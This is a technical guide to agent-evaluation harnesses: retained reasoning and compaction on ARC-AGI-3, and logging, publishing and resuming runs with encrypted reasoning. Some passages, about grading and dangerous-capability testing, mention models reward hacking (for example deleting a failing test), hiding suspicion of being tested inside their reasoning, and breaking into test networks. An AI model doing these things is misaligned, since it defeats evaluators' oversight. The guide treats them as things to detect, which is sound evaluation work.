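OpenAI's 2025 guide for o3 and o4-mini includes an early measurement. With the same prompt and setup, returning the reasoning items improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a benchmark where models fix real bugs in software projects. The guide doesn't name the model tested or specify whether 3% means percentage points. The figure concerns reasoning within a turn, because at that time OpenAI discarded reasoning from earlier turns and said its models were trained to do without it.

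The figure is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI and ARC Prize measured far larger effects in 2026, though on a different kind of task and with a second change made at the same time.

Both used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks. The agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline. Memory is unusually important in this setup because a model that has worked out what a coloured square does may have recorded that only in its reasoning, whereas a model fixing a bug can reread the source code.

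GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, did badly on these games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders of OpenAI explain why they thought the official harness was partly responsible. It discarded the model's reasoning after every game action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

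They reran the model through the Responses API, retaining its reasoning and using compaction instead of truncation. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. They observed that the model needed less thinking per action once it could build on its earlier reasoning.

This is good evidence that the two settings together matter a lot, but weaker evidence that retained reasoning matters alone, since OpenAI published no score for either setting by itself. OpenAI also had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score. Still, its explanation fits the token count, because a model that has to rediscover the rules at each move would probably write more and learn less.

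### The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context features the provider designed for its model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, these features preserved encrypted reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations.

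The headline scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* are 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, on a set of games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. These are the best results for each harness, and they come from different effort levels. The full results allow a closer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
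|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

From low to max effort, the Standard score more than triples, while the Provider Adapter score hardly changes. One likely explanation is that the model has to rebuild much of its understanding at every step in the Standard harness, which more effort helps it do, but needs less effort per step when it can keep its earlier work. The Provider Adapter scores are also already too close to the maximum to rise much further. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so a difference as small as that between 98.4% and 99.9% may be due to chance.

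On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.66 times faster.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a technology news article, uses the row for "none" to argue that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That row needs some caution, because OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests with effort set to `none`. Those runs may have sent no effort value and got the model's default. That would explain why the Standard score is close to the medium score and twice the low score, but neither organisation confirms this. The argument works just as well without this row, because the adapter result at low effort (98.0%) is also far above the Standard result at max.

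ARC Prize's results don't show how much of the gap comes from retained reasoning, because its two harnesses differ in both reasoning and compaction, and it reports no run with only one of them changed. Separating the effects would require running the same games with and without retained reasoning, and in each case with and without compaction. The effects might not simply add up. Retained reasoning fills the context window faster, so it could raise scores much more when compaction makes room. Until someone runs that test, it would be wrong to attribute 37 points, or any other part of the difference, to encrypted reasoning.

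### How the scores were misread

Many readers saw a different comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July. TNW points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and admits that its own launch coverage compared the two scores without mentioning this.

Astra is still a much better player than Sol. On the Standard harness alone, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a like-for-like improvement of about 55 points. The popular version of the comparison makes the improvement look like 92 points.

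The reverse problem had appeared in July, when OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol seemed to beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* noted that OpenAI hadn't used the official test environment. OpenAI also used the public set of games, while ARC Prize's leaderboard uses the unpublished set, and there is no simple way to convert scores between them. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the unpublished games, but in the official harness Sol scored 7.8% on those and 13.3% on the public ones.

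ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026, puts GPT-5.6 (7.78%) and the GPT-6 models (99.95%) in the same ARC-AGI-3 column. Anyone copying scores from the list should first check which harness was used for each one.

### What a fair comparison needs

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, defended using provider features after OpenAI published its July results. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general API settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported.

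His position is reasonable, but a common interface is also useful because it shows how models compare when they all have to rely on the same visible notes. ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. However, a common interface doesn't affect all models equally. OpenAI says its current models are trained and deployed with their reasoning retained, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. The score of a model trained without retained reasoning would probably drop less. Evaluators who can afford it should run both versions, as ARC Prize now does, and keep the results separate.

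If the purpose is to compare the models themselves, the evaluator should hold the following fixed:

- **The reasoning that stays in context.** On Anthropic's models, the clearing strategy can change the default. On OpenAI's, the common setting has to be `current_turn` if any of the models predates GPT-5.6.
- **The division into turns.** Tool results should arrive as tool results for every model, and any "continue" messages should follow the same rule.
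- **The treatment of a full context window.** This includes the method and the point at which it starts. A limit in tokens and a limit in characters can differ a lot for ordinary text, though OpenAI says they were nearly the same for these game grids.
- **The tasks and the number of runs.** A public subset can't stand in for a hidden one.

Reasoning effort is harder to equalise, because "high" may not mean the same amount of work at every company. Reporting several levels, with the cost of each, is more informative than choosing one. Compaction can't be made fully equal either if each provider summarises in its own way, so the evaluator should then name the feature, its settings and the date to show readers what the score includes.

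Another reason to include the provider's recommended settings in tests of dangerous capabilities is that a low score from a minimal harness shouldn't be used as an upper limit on what the model can do. A model that fails to break into a test network while the harness discards its reasoning might succeed for a customer who keeps that reasoning. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled a score without any change to the model, and an attacker with API access could turn on the same settings.

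Evaluators can also measure the effect on their own tasks. With GPT-5.6 and tasks that have several turns, they can run a sample several times with `all_turns` and several times with `current_turn`, changing only that setting. If the scores are about the same, a difference in this setting probably won't distort a comparison on that benchmark. This test doesn't cover an evaluation that consists of one long turn, because both values keep the reasoning from the turn in progress.

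## Logging a run so that it can be examined and continued later

Evaluators probably need to plan logging before a run starts. If the harness doesn't save a reasoning block when it arrives, they usually can't recover it. Some settings also determine whether the API returns encrypted reasoning at all, and these must be set before the first request.

### The procedure

1. Before the run, turn on reasoning summaries and, where there is a choice, have the provider return encrypted reasoning instead of storing it. On Anthropic's newest models, also send the beta header `thinking-binding-controls-2026-08-01`. With this header, as of September 2026, each response lists any reasoning blocks that Anthropic dropped from the request.
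2. Write each request body to disk exactly as the harness sends it, with the system prompt, the tool definitions and the whole history. Save any images and documents too, because a URL may return a different file next week.
3. Save each response body exactly as it arrives, with every block in its original order, including the empty and redacted ones.
4. Add what the two bodies leave out, such as the platform, the account, the headers, the harness version and the provider's request ID. Leave out the API key.
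5. Save the state of the test environment after each tool call, or enough information to rebuild it.
6. After a few steps, compare each request with the one before it, so that a faulty harness doesn't spoil the whole evaluation.

The request itself is worth logging because a framework's record of a call can differ from what the framework sent. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, argues for logging what crossed the network rather than relying on the framework's own log. The auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) saves the context the harness assembles before each call and the request it sends. It also saves the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because a name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

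In Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the settings an evaluator chooses can differ from those the model runs with. An evaluator can set the reasoning effort option to `none` for Claude Opus 5.5, but that model can't turn reasoning off. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, Inspect then omits the setting and the model reasons at its default effort. Someone who saw only the evaluator's configuration would think the model had answered without reasoning. Leaving effort unset is also risky, because the same configuration then runs at high effort on Opus 5 and medium effort on Opus 5.5.

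The environment needs the same care, even when the replay calls no model. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the agents' recorded code from 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Restoring the declared settings reproduced the printed output, database changes and test verdict in 42 runs. Also resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised that number to 68.

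Most of that difference was in the printed output. Comparing only the databases and verdicts reduced the gap from 26 runs to four. That is reassuring for someone who only wants the final score, but an agent reads the printed output before choosing its next action, so a difference there could change the rest of a resumed run.

### A log record for one step

This is a record for step 3 of the date-parser run, where the model edits the parser. It uses Anthropic's format, with the IDs and ciphertext cut short:

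```json
{
  "run": "date-parser-017",
  "turn": 1,
  "step": 3,
  "attempt": 1,
  "time": "2026-11-27T10:14:02Z",
  "platform": "Claude API",
  "account": "evals-team",
  "harness_version": "4f2c9e1",
  "context_rule": "model default, no clearing or compaction",
  "request_headers": {
    "anthropic-version": "2023-06-01",
    "anthropic-beta": "thinking-binding-controls-2026-08-01"
  },
  "request_body": {
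    "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
    "max_tokens": 16000,
    "thinking": { "type": "adaptive", "display": "summarized" },
    "output_config": { "effort": "high" },
    "system": "You are a coding agent.",
    "tools": [
      { "name": "run_tests", "description": "Run all tests.",
        "input_schema": { "type": "object", "properties": {} } },
      { "name": "read_file", "description": "Read a file.",
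        "input_schema": { "type": "object",
          "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } } } },
      { "name": "edit_file", "description": "Replace text in a file.",
        "input_schema": { "type": "object",
          "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" },
            "old": { "type": "string" }, "new": { "type": "string" } } } }
    ],
    "messages": [
      { "role": "user", "content": "Fix the failing test." },
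      { "role": "assistant", "content": [
        { "type": "thinking", "thinking": "I'll run the tests first.",
          "signature": "EqQBCk..." },
        { "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "name": "run_tests",
          "input": {} } ] },
      { "role": "user", "content": [
        { "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
          "content": "1 failed: 03/04/2026 gave 3 April, expected 4 March" } ] },
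      { "role": "assistant", "content": [
        { "type": "thinking", "thinking": "The parser may swap day and month.",
          "signature": "EosnCk..." },
        { "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_02", "name": "read_file",
          "input": { "path": "date_parser.py" } } ] },
      { "role": "user", "content": [
        { "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_02",
          "content": "# Dates put the day first\nORDER = 'DMY'" } ] }
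    ]
  },
  "http_status": 200,
  "request_id": "req_011C...",
  "response_body": {
    "id": "msg_01...",
    "type": "message",
    "role": "assistant",
    "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
    "content": [
      { "type": "thinking",
        "thinking": "The comment says day first, but the test is authoritative.",
        "signature": "Es8CCk..." },
      { "type": "thinking", "thinking": "", "signature": "EqMBCk..." },
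      { "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_03", "name": "edit_file",
        "input": { "path": "date_parser.py", "old": "'DMY'", "new": "'MDY'" } }
    ],
    "stop_reason": "tool_use",
    "usage": { "input_tokens": 1460, "output_tokens": 985 },
    "input_transformations": []
  },
  "environment": { "files_after": "step-03.tar", "random_seed": 17 }
}
```

The second `thinking` block is empty even though the request specified summaries. It may be a progress update. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, progress updates can come back empty under any display setting. The harness keeps the empty block like any other.

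The empty `input_transformations` list means the API dropped no reasoning blocks from this request. An entry would give the position of a dropped block and the reason it was dropped. `prefix_binding_mismatch` means something before the block changed, and `model_binding_mismatch` means the current model can't read a block from the model that produced it. In a streamed response, the list arrives in the opening `message_start` event, so a harness that collects only content will miss it.

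The record includes the account because some models' reasoning blocks work only in the account that produced them. A record for OpenAI would include the `output` list instead of `content`, plus the `store` setting and the `reasoning.context` value from the response.

Since every request repeats the history, a log with full request bodies grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A harness can store each message once and refer to it from later records, as long as it can rebuild the exact request. Inspect's logs store repeated messages only once. UK AISI's *Log Files* says that this and better compression made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

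### How harnesses lose reasoning blocks

| Fault in the harness | What the log contains | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps only blocks of type `thinking` | No redacted blocks | A 400 error on the next request, only in runs that had a redacted block |
| It rebuilds messages from its own format | Text and tool calls, with reasoning blocks altered or missing | A 400 error if blocks are altered or some are missing, often no error if all are |
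| It collects only text while streaming | Reasoning summaries with empty signatures | An invalid signature error when the harness returns the block |
| It saves only item IDs | An ID such as `rs_01` and no ciphertext | No sign until the provider deletes its copy |
| It saves a response that broke off | A message with no stop reason and perhaps no tool call | Later requests may fail, or the model may continue from a fragment |

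AWS also sells access to Claude, and its *Thinking encryption* documentation could lead developers into the first fault. It says that Claude 4 models don't produce redacted thinking blocks, so a developer might leave out the code to handle them. Anthropic's newer documentation says that the API might still return these blocks and doesn't limit this to older models, so a harness should handle them for every Claude model.

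Anthropic's invalid signature error has two versions with different causes. As of October 2026, according to Anthropic, a message that stops after "Invalid `signature` in `thinking` block" means the signature is damaged, perhaps because the harness truncated it. If the message adds that the block belongs to a different conversation, the signature is intact but the harness changed something earlier in the history. This version usually ends with a sentence identifying the change. That sentence belongs in the log, but code shouldn't depend on its wording, which Anthropic warns may change.

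Losing every reasoning block is the most dangerous fault in the table, because in adaptive mode a history with no reasoning blocks can still pass validation, according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

Established frameworks have had similar bugs. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists fixes from 15 October that let Grok and Meta's Muse models keep their reasoning across turns when Inspect reaches them through LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many providers. Another fix, ten days later, stopped logged inputs and outputs from changing when an agent edited a message afterwards. Before that fix, an agent that shortened an old tool result at step 10 could have altered the log of step 3 without any sign to the reader. A harness that writes each request to disk before sending it avoids this.

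Anthropic recommends assembling streamed messages with its library's helper, `stream.get_final_message()`. The stop reason comes near the end of the stream, so it never arrives if the connection breaks before then. The harness should save the partial message as a failed attempt, keep it out of the history and send the request again. If the harness treats the partial message as finished, every later request may fail, because some Claude models have rejected histories in which an assistant message ends with a reasoning block.

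The API treats a response that reached its length limit as complete and gives it the stop reason `max_tokens`. Anthropic says to continue such a response by returning it unchanged and adding a new user message with a result for each tool call in it.

### Comparing consecutive requests

Anthropic (September 2026) documents a test for a harness. The developer captures the exact request bodies over a few normal turns, including a compaction or a change of tools if the harness does either. The developer then checks that the system prompt, tool definitions and message history in each pair of consecutive requests match byte for byte up to the newly added messages.

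In the date-parser run, the request at step 4 should begin with the entire request from step 3, which ends with the parser's source code, followed by the model's edit and the confirmation. A common reason for a mismatch is a system prompt that includes the current time. Another is a reminder that the harness adds after each tool result and deletes before the next request.

The test has one gap. Suppose the harness drops reasoning block 2 before it sends step 3, and leaves it out of every later request as well. The requests at steps 3 and 4 then match, although both lack the block. To catch this, the evaluator should also compare each response with the copy of it in the next request. For records in the format above, a few lines of Python do both:

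```python
for a, b in zip(records, records[1:]):
    old, new = a["request_body"], b["request_body"]
    n = len(old["messages"])
    assert new["system"] == old["system"]
    assert new["tools"] == old["tools"]
    assert new["messages"][:n] == old["messages"]
    assert new["messages"][n]["content"] == a["response_body"]["content"]
```

This version compares parsed values, so it ignores differences in spacing and field order. It will report a harness that moves its caching markers between requests, although Anthropic says this doesn't harm the reasoning. It can't detect that an image has changed if the URL stays the same. If the harness itself shortens the history, the comparison has to restart from that point.

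Anthropic suggests confirming the result against the API by setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block`, running a normal session and checking that no `prefix_binding_mismatch` entries appear. For the evaluation itself, `error` is the safer value, because a crashed run is easier to notice than one that continued without its reasoning. Evaluators who use Anthropic's batch interface should set `error` explicitly, since that interface drops failing blocks by default.

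### Stored responses and client-held reasoning

If OpenAI stores the reasoning, a log of item IDs is useful for about 30 days. An evaluator may not be able to keep the reasoning for longer by downloading the ciphertext within that time. A developer who tried this in 2025 received the error "Encrypted content cannot be requested for persisted responses." In a forum post, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, the developer complained that this prevents anyone from continuing a conversation after 30 days. The developer couldn't turn storage off because background processing required it.

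OpenAI may have changed this since, and evaluators can check in a minute by trying it on one response. Until that works, they should assume that they have to choose before the run. Inspect turns on background processing by default for OpenAI's pro models and pro mode. If background processing still requires storage, logs from those runs may contain no ciphertext even when the evaluator's other logs do.

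According to another forum thread, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, `encrypted_content` can be null. A check for encrypted reasoning should therefore look for a value in every reasoning item, not just the field name.

One advantage of storage is that the evaluator can fetch a response again within the 30 days and compare its visible parts with the log. Client-held reasoning is better for anything that needs to last longer, because the evaluator decides how long to keep the ciphertext, although the provider still decides whether to accept it.

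### How existing log formats represent hidden reasoning

Inspect converts every provider's reasoning into a common type called `ContentReasoning` and displays it separately from the answer. This makes logs from several providers easier to read, but UK AISI's guide doesn't specify which field of the type holds the ciphertext. An evaluator can find out by copying the first characters of a signature from a raw response and searching for them in the converted message.

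By default, according to UK AISI, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. The option `--log-model-api` saves them for every call. Without it, someone who opens a log and checks only step 1 could easily conclude that every step has a raw copy. Inspect always saves the provider's response IDs and, for several providers including OpenAI and Anthropic, also saves request IDs, except in batch mode. With these IDs, an evaluator can at least ask the provider about a particular call.

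Inspect's `reasoning_history` option controls how much earlier reasoning Inspect sends back to the model. Its values are `none`, `last`, `all` and `auto` (the default). The setting can change what the model sees, so the log should include it.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, distinguishes redacted reasoning from other reasoning by giving its reasoning block separate optional fields for text, a signature and redacted content. The redacted content is binary, so a harness has to encode it as text before writing it to a JSON file. For Amazon Bedrock, AWS's *ReasoningContentBlockDelta* defines redacted content and the signature as alternatives, so a single piece of a streamed response can contain only one of them. A logger designed to read both from the same piece will fail or lose data.

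OpenRouter's common format puts several providers' fields in one item, `OutputReasoningItem`. It has a summary, an `encrypted_content` field, a `signature` field and a `format` field that can be "unknown". A log in this format should keep all of them, since the provider may need the exact combination back.

AG-UI, a format for sending an agent's events to a user interface, has a separate event for encrypted reasoning. A receiving program that can't match this event to a message should warn and may drop the event, but must not stop the run. That rule is sensible for a chat window, but in an evaluation a missing block might show up only as a warning, so the evaluator needs to save the warnings as well.

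### What re-scoring can still do

*BTS-AgentBench* (2026) re-scores runs by applying a frozen evaluator to the saved messages, tool calls and outputs, which stay readable when the reasoning is encrypted. A new grader can use these records to check the final answer, count tool calls or find every edit to a test file. If the environment was also saved, the grader can rerun the tests. If the grader is a model, the log should also include its prompt, version and responses.

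Token counts also remain in the log. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) released its transcripts with instructions for re-scoring them, and recorded reasoning tokens for every sample. Its main experiments produced 868 million output tokens, of which 334 million (38%) were reasoning. If a log has a similar share of reasoning, all of it encrypted and without summaries, more than a third of the output is unreadable to a grader.

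How much this matters depends on the grader. A check for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, can often rely on the model's actions, such as a tool call that deletes a failing test. The date-parser run is harder to grade because the same edit could come from an honest reading of the test or from a decision to pass it by any means.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem when checking for evaluation awareness, that is, for signs that a model thinks it is being tested, because the model may never mention this suspicion outside its reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning help, but as with plans to tamper with a test, finding no mention in a summary is only weak evidence that the model had no such suspicion.

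The more serious mistake is to run such a grader on empty blocks and count the results. Suppose it flags 14 of 200 runs of Opus 4.6, for which summaries are on by default, and none of 200 runs of Opus 4.7, for which they are off. If the harness didn't request summaries, the second result is not evidence about the model. The grader should return "not assessable" when there is no readable reasoning, and the report should count those runs separately. An outsider who needs the original reasoning has to get it through the provider, as investigators did for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by working on OpenAI's premises.

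When re-scoring changes a result, the old one should stay in the log. Inspect's score editor keeps it automatically and has fields for who made each change and why. UK AISI warns that re-scoring a log runs code and uses settings named in the log, so evaluators should only re-score logs from sources they trust.

### Publishing the log

Evaluators often publish logs so that others can check their work, but even the readable parts may contain secrets. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 sessions of one developer's work with coding agents and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them. Only 44 of the 1,326 affected records were human prompts. The rest were the agents' messages and tool arguments, because agents repeat secrets they come across.

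An agent that repeats a password in its messages may well repeat it in its reasoning too. A program that finds and removes passwords in the readable text can't find them in the encrypted reasoning. Encryption alone doesn't make the log safe to publish. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that encrypted reasoning in publicly shared logs exposed credentials and personal data to third parties.

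The encrypted blocks may still be worth publishing, because without them nobody else can continue the run with its original reasoning, and an auditor working with the provider would have nothing to decrypt. But most readers couldn't use them, especially where the blocks work only in the original account. Publication also can't be undone if someone later finds a way to read the blocks.

For most evaluations, it is better to keep the complete log private and publish a copy without the ciphertext. The ciphertext includes the `signature` fields of ordinary reasoning blocks, the `data` fields of redacted blocks, `encrypted_content`, and thought signatures. The published copy can replace each removed value with its length and a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of the data. Readers can then see where the model reasoned and roughly how much, and an auditor who later receives the private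 log can check its blocks against the published hashes. The raw requests need the same treatment because each one repeats the earlier blocks.

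## Resuming a logged run from a middle step

Suppose the machine running the date-parser evaluation crashes after step 3, and the evaluator wants to continue from step 4 a month later. The harness can build the next request from the log record for step 3:

```python
from copy import deepcopy

body = deepcopy(step3["request_body"])
body["messages"] += [
    {"role": "assistant", "content": step3["response_body"]["content"]},
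    {"role": "user", "content": [
        {"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_03",
         "content": edit_result}]},
]
body["thinking"]["block_binding"] = {"prefix_mismatch_behavior": "error"}
```

The log may be missing the result of the edit, because a harness often saves a tool result only as part of the next request. In that case, the harness can restore the files from step 2 and redo the edit. The new result comes after all three reasoning blocks, so it can't invalidate any of them.

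The last line of the code makes Anthropic's API reject the request if anything before a reasoning block has changed. Even a correctly built request may not give the model its old reasoning, because that also depends on the account, model and platform the evaluator uses, and on whether the provider still offers the model.

### Anthropic's prefix check

When a harness sends reasoning blocks back, Anthropic's API uses each block's signature to check whether the requested model can read the block. On the newest models, it also uses the signature to check whether the block still follows the same prefix as when the model produced it. Anthropic defined the prefix in September 2026 as the system prompt, the set of tools and every message before the block.

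Each block therefore has its own prefix. In the date-parser run, the source code arrives between blocks 2 and 3. If the harness changes one character of that source code, block 3 fails the check, but blocks 1 and 2 still pass. A change to the system prompt makes all three fail.

The reasoning blocks aren't part of the prefix, but each one records which block came before it, even across turns. This check allows a harness to remove block 1 and keep blocks 2 and 3, but if the harness removes only block 2, block 3 fails the check.

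These are the effects of common changes, according to Anthropic:

| Change between requests | Reasoning blocks after the change |
|---|---|
| Adding messages at the end | Valid |
| Changing `max_tokens`, effort or any other setting outside the system prompt, tools and messages | Valid |
| Adding, moving or removing caching markers | Valid |
| Removing every reasoning block before a certain point | Valid |
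| Adding a tool marked `defer_loading` that nothing refers to yet | Valid |
| Using a new URL for an image whose bytes are the same | Valid |
| Changing the system prompt | Invalid |
| Adding an ordinary tool, or removing, renaming or editing one | Invalid |
| Editing, reordering or deleting an earlier message | Invalid |
| Removing a reasoning block from the middle | Invalid |
| Using a URL that now returns a different image | Invalid |

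A resumed run can easily fail this check even if the original run passed it. Many harnesses generate the system prompt and tool definitions when they start. If the prompt includes the current date, or a developer has since corrected a typo in a tool description, every block in the log becomes invalid. The harness should copy both from the saved request instead of regenerating them.

The harness should also send the model the original tool results. It can repeat the logged tool calls to restore the files in the test environment, but the new results may differ slightly, for example if a test runner prints its running time. Putting those results in the history would then make every later reasoning block fail.

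The prefix check also allows some changes that an evaluator shouldn't make. If the harness raises the effort level at step 4, every block remains valid, but the later steps use different settings from the earlier ones. Passing the check shows that the reasoning still has its original history, but not that the resumed run is comparable with the others.

If the evaluator has to tell the model something new, such as that a tool has stopped working, Anthropic recommends adding a message with the role `system` at the current point in the history. In a series of tool calls, this message must go after the tool result. This keeps all the old blocks valid. The new message still changes the run, so the evaluator should report it.

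### Resuming after the history was shortened

Anthropic's API checks the conversation as the client sends it, not the shortened copy that the server may make for the model. Clearing old tool results or reasoning on Anthropic's server therefore doesn't invalidate anything. If the server has compacted the conversation, the checked prefix starts at the most recent compaction block, so the log needs to include that block and the reasoning blocks after it.

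If a harness shortens the history itself, the reasoning it keeps may fail the check. Anthropic says the simplest method is safe, which is to replace the whole conversation with one summary and start again without any old reasoning. A common alternative is to summarise the oldest messages but keep the latest ones word for word. The reasoning in those latest messages fails the check because the model produced it after the full history, and it now follows a summary.

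The harness can still keep the text and tool calls in recent messages and remove only the reasoning blocks. It can also use on-demand compaction, which Anthropic introduced in beta on 14 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the API returns a signed summary block, which the harness sends in place of the older messages. On models with the prefix check, the reasoning in the messages after that summary can stay valid.

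### Rejecting the request or dropping the blocks

When a block fails the prefix check, the result depends on `prefix_mismatch_behavior`. The default, `error`, rejects the request with status code 400 and identifies the first block that failed. Sending the same request again won't help. With `drop_block`, the API removes that block and every reasoning block after it, then continues.

Suppose the harness has altered the source code from step 2 and the evaluator chooses `drop_block`. With the beta header from the log record, the response to step 4 would include this:

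```json
"input_transformations": [
  { "type": "thinking_dropped",
    "path": "messages.5.content.0",
    "reason": "prefix_binding_mismatch" },
  { "type": "thinking_dropped",
    "path": "messages.5.content.1",
    "reason": "prefix_binding_mismatch" }
]
```

Messages are numbered from zero, so message 5 is the model's response at step 3. It has two entries because it contains two `thinking` blocks. The model's context now includes blocks 1 and 2 and its edit to the parser, but no longer includes the reasoning behind that edit.

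The setting applies to a single request, and the invalid blocks stay in the harness's history, so the harness has to send `drop_block` again at every later step. It should also save each `input_transformations` list so that a reader can see which blocks were dropped at each step.

Anthropic said in September that dropping reasoning once, for example when compacting a conversation, has little effect. In December, it warned that dropping blocks can significantly increase output tokens and advised against it as a long-term setting. It gave no figures for either statement. The September example also isn't a close match for a resumed evaluation, because compaction leaves the model with a summary of its work, whereas `drop_block` leaves only the visible messages and tool calls.

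For a resumed evaluation, `error` is the better first choice. Most prefix errors come from a harness that rebuilt something it should have copied, and the evaluator can fix that without losing any reasoning. If part of the original history cannot be recovered, `drop_block` at least lets the run continue.

Anthropic (October 2026) says that the controls work only in adaptive mode on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. With up-front thinking turned off, the harness has to keep the history unchanged or remove the affected blocks itself.

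### Models and accounts with the check

Whether Anthropic enforces the prefix check depends on the model and, for some models, on the age of the account. This was the position in December 2026, according to Anthropic:

| Model | Accounts created before 31 August 2026 | Accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Enforced | Enforced |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Not enforced | Enforced |

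The cut-off is midnight UTC at the start of 31 August. It is less clear whether Mythos 5.1 runs the check. Anthropic said in September that the model didn't, but in November included it among the models that do. The December list leaves it out.

Anthropic announced in September that later models would enforce the check for everyone. The next three models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, still exempted older accounts. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, were the first without that exemption.

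On an exempt account, the API detects the changed prefix but still gives the block to the model. According to Anthropic, responses to requests with the beta header have reported this as `thinking_mismatch_allowed` since 14 September. An entry in `input_transformations` therefore doesn't always mean that the API withheld the block, so a grader has to read the `type` field.

As a result, two evaluators can send the same request to the same model and get different results. For example, an institute with an account from 2025 could publish an Opus 5.5 log in which the harness rewrote an earlier message. The institute can resume the run with all its reasoning, but a university that opened its account in October gets an error when it tries. Developers with an older account can catch this problem before publishing a harness by setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior` explicitly, which makes the API enforce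 the check for that request.

An evaluator can test whether an account is exempt by sending a request with an edited history and no beta header. According to Anthropic, a 400 error that mentions the header means the API enforces the check.

Anthropic applies the same account dates to customers of Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, but its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* (November 2026) says the check runs only on "some cloud platforms". AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* confirms a changed history causes a 400 error on Bedrock. OpenRouter says enforcement depends on which provider serves the request. OpenRouter passes the error on to the customer and doesn't remove any blocks itself.

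### Why Anthropic added the check

The stated purpose is to hinder distillation. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. In September, Anthropic also argued more generally that reasoning a model produced under one set of instructions shouldn't be usable under another, possibly hostile, set. The attack researchers published in 2026 gives this concern some practical basis.

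An evaluator who only wants to continue a run can comply with the rule, because continuing doesn't require changing the history. The rule mainly hinders evaluators who alter histories as experiments, and those whose harnesses made small edits that nobody had noticed. The error may help the second group find these edits. A harness that deletes reminders from its history, for example, was giving the model a different conversation from the one its reasoning referred to.

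### A complete log in the wrong account

Some reasoning blocks work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. Anthropic introduced this rule, called account binding here, with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026. By December it also covered Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same parent organisation on its own platform, the same AWS organisation or the same Google Cloud organisation.

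If an unlinked account sends one of these blocks, the API drops it and the request still succeeds. Account age makes no difference, and no setting makes the API return an error instead.

This is a serious limitation for an outside auditor. Suppose the date-parser evaluation used Sonnet 5.5, and the evaluator gives an auditor the entire log, including every signature. The auditor sends the request for step 4 from another account. The model receives the task, the source code and its earlier edit, but none of blocks 1 to 3. It might now undo the edit because of the comment about day-first dates. The auditor could wrongly conclude that the original result was a fluke or that the evaluator misreported it.

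Anthropic compares the effect to a compaction, with a slower response and more tokens used. As with `drop_block`, this comparison understates the loss for an agent whose plan exists only in its reasoning, because no summary replaces that reasoning.

The auditor shouldn't rely on `input_transformations` to reveal the loss. In September, Anthropic described two reasons for dropping a block: a changed prefix and a model that can't read the block. Account binding came later, and Anthropic described it without specifying whether blocks dropped for that reason appear in `input_transformations`.

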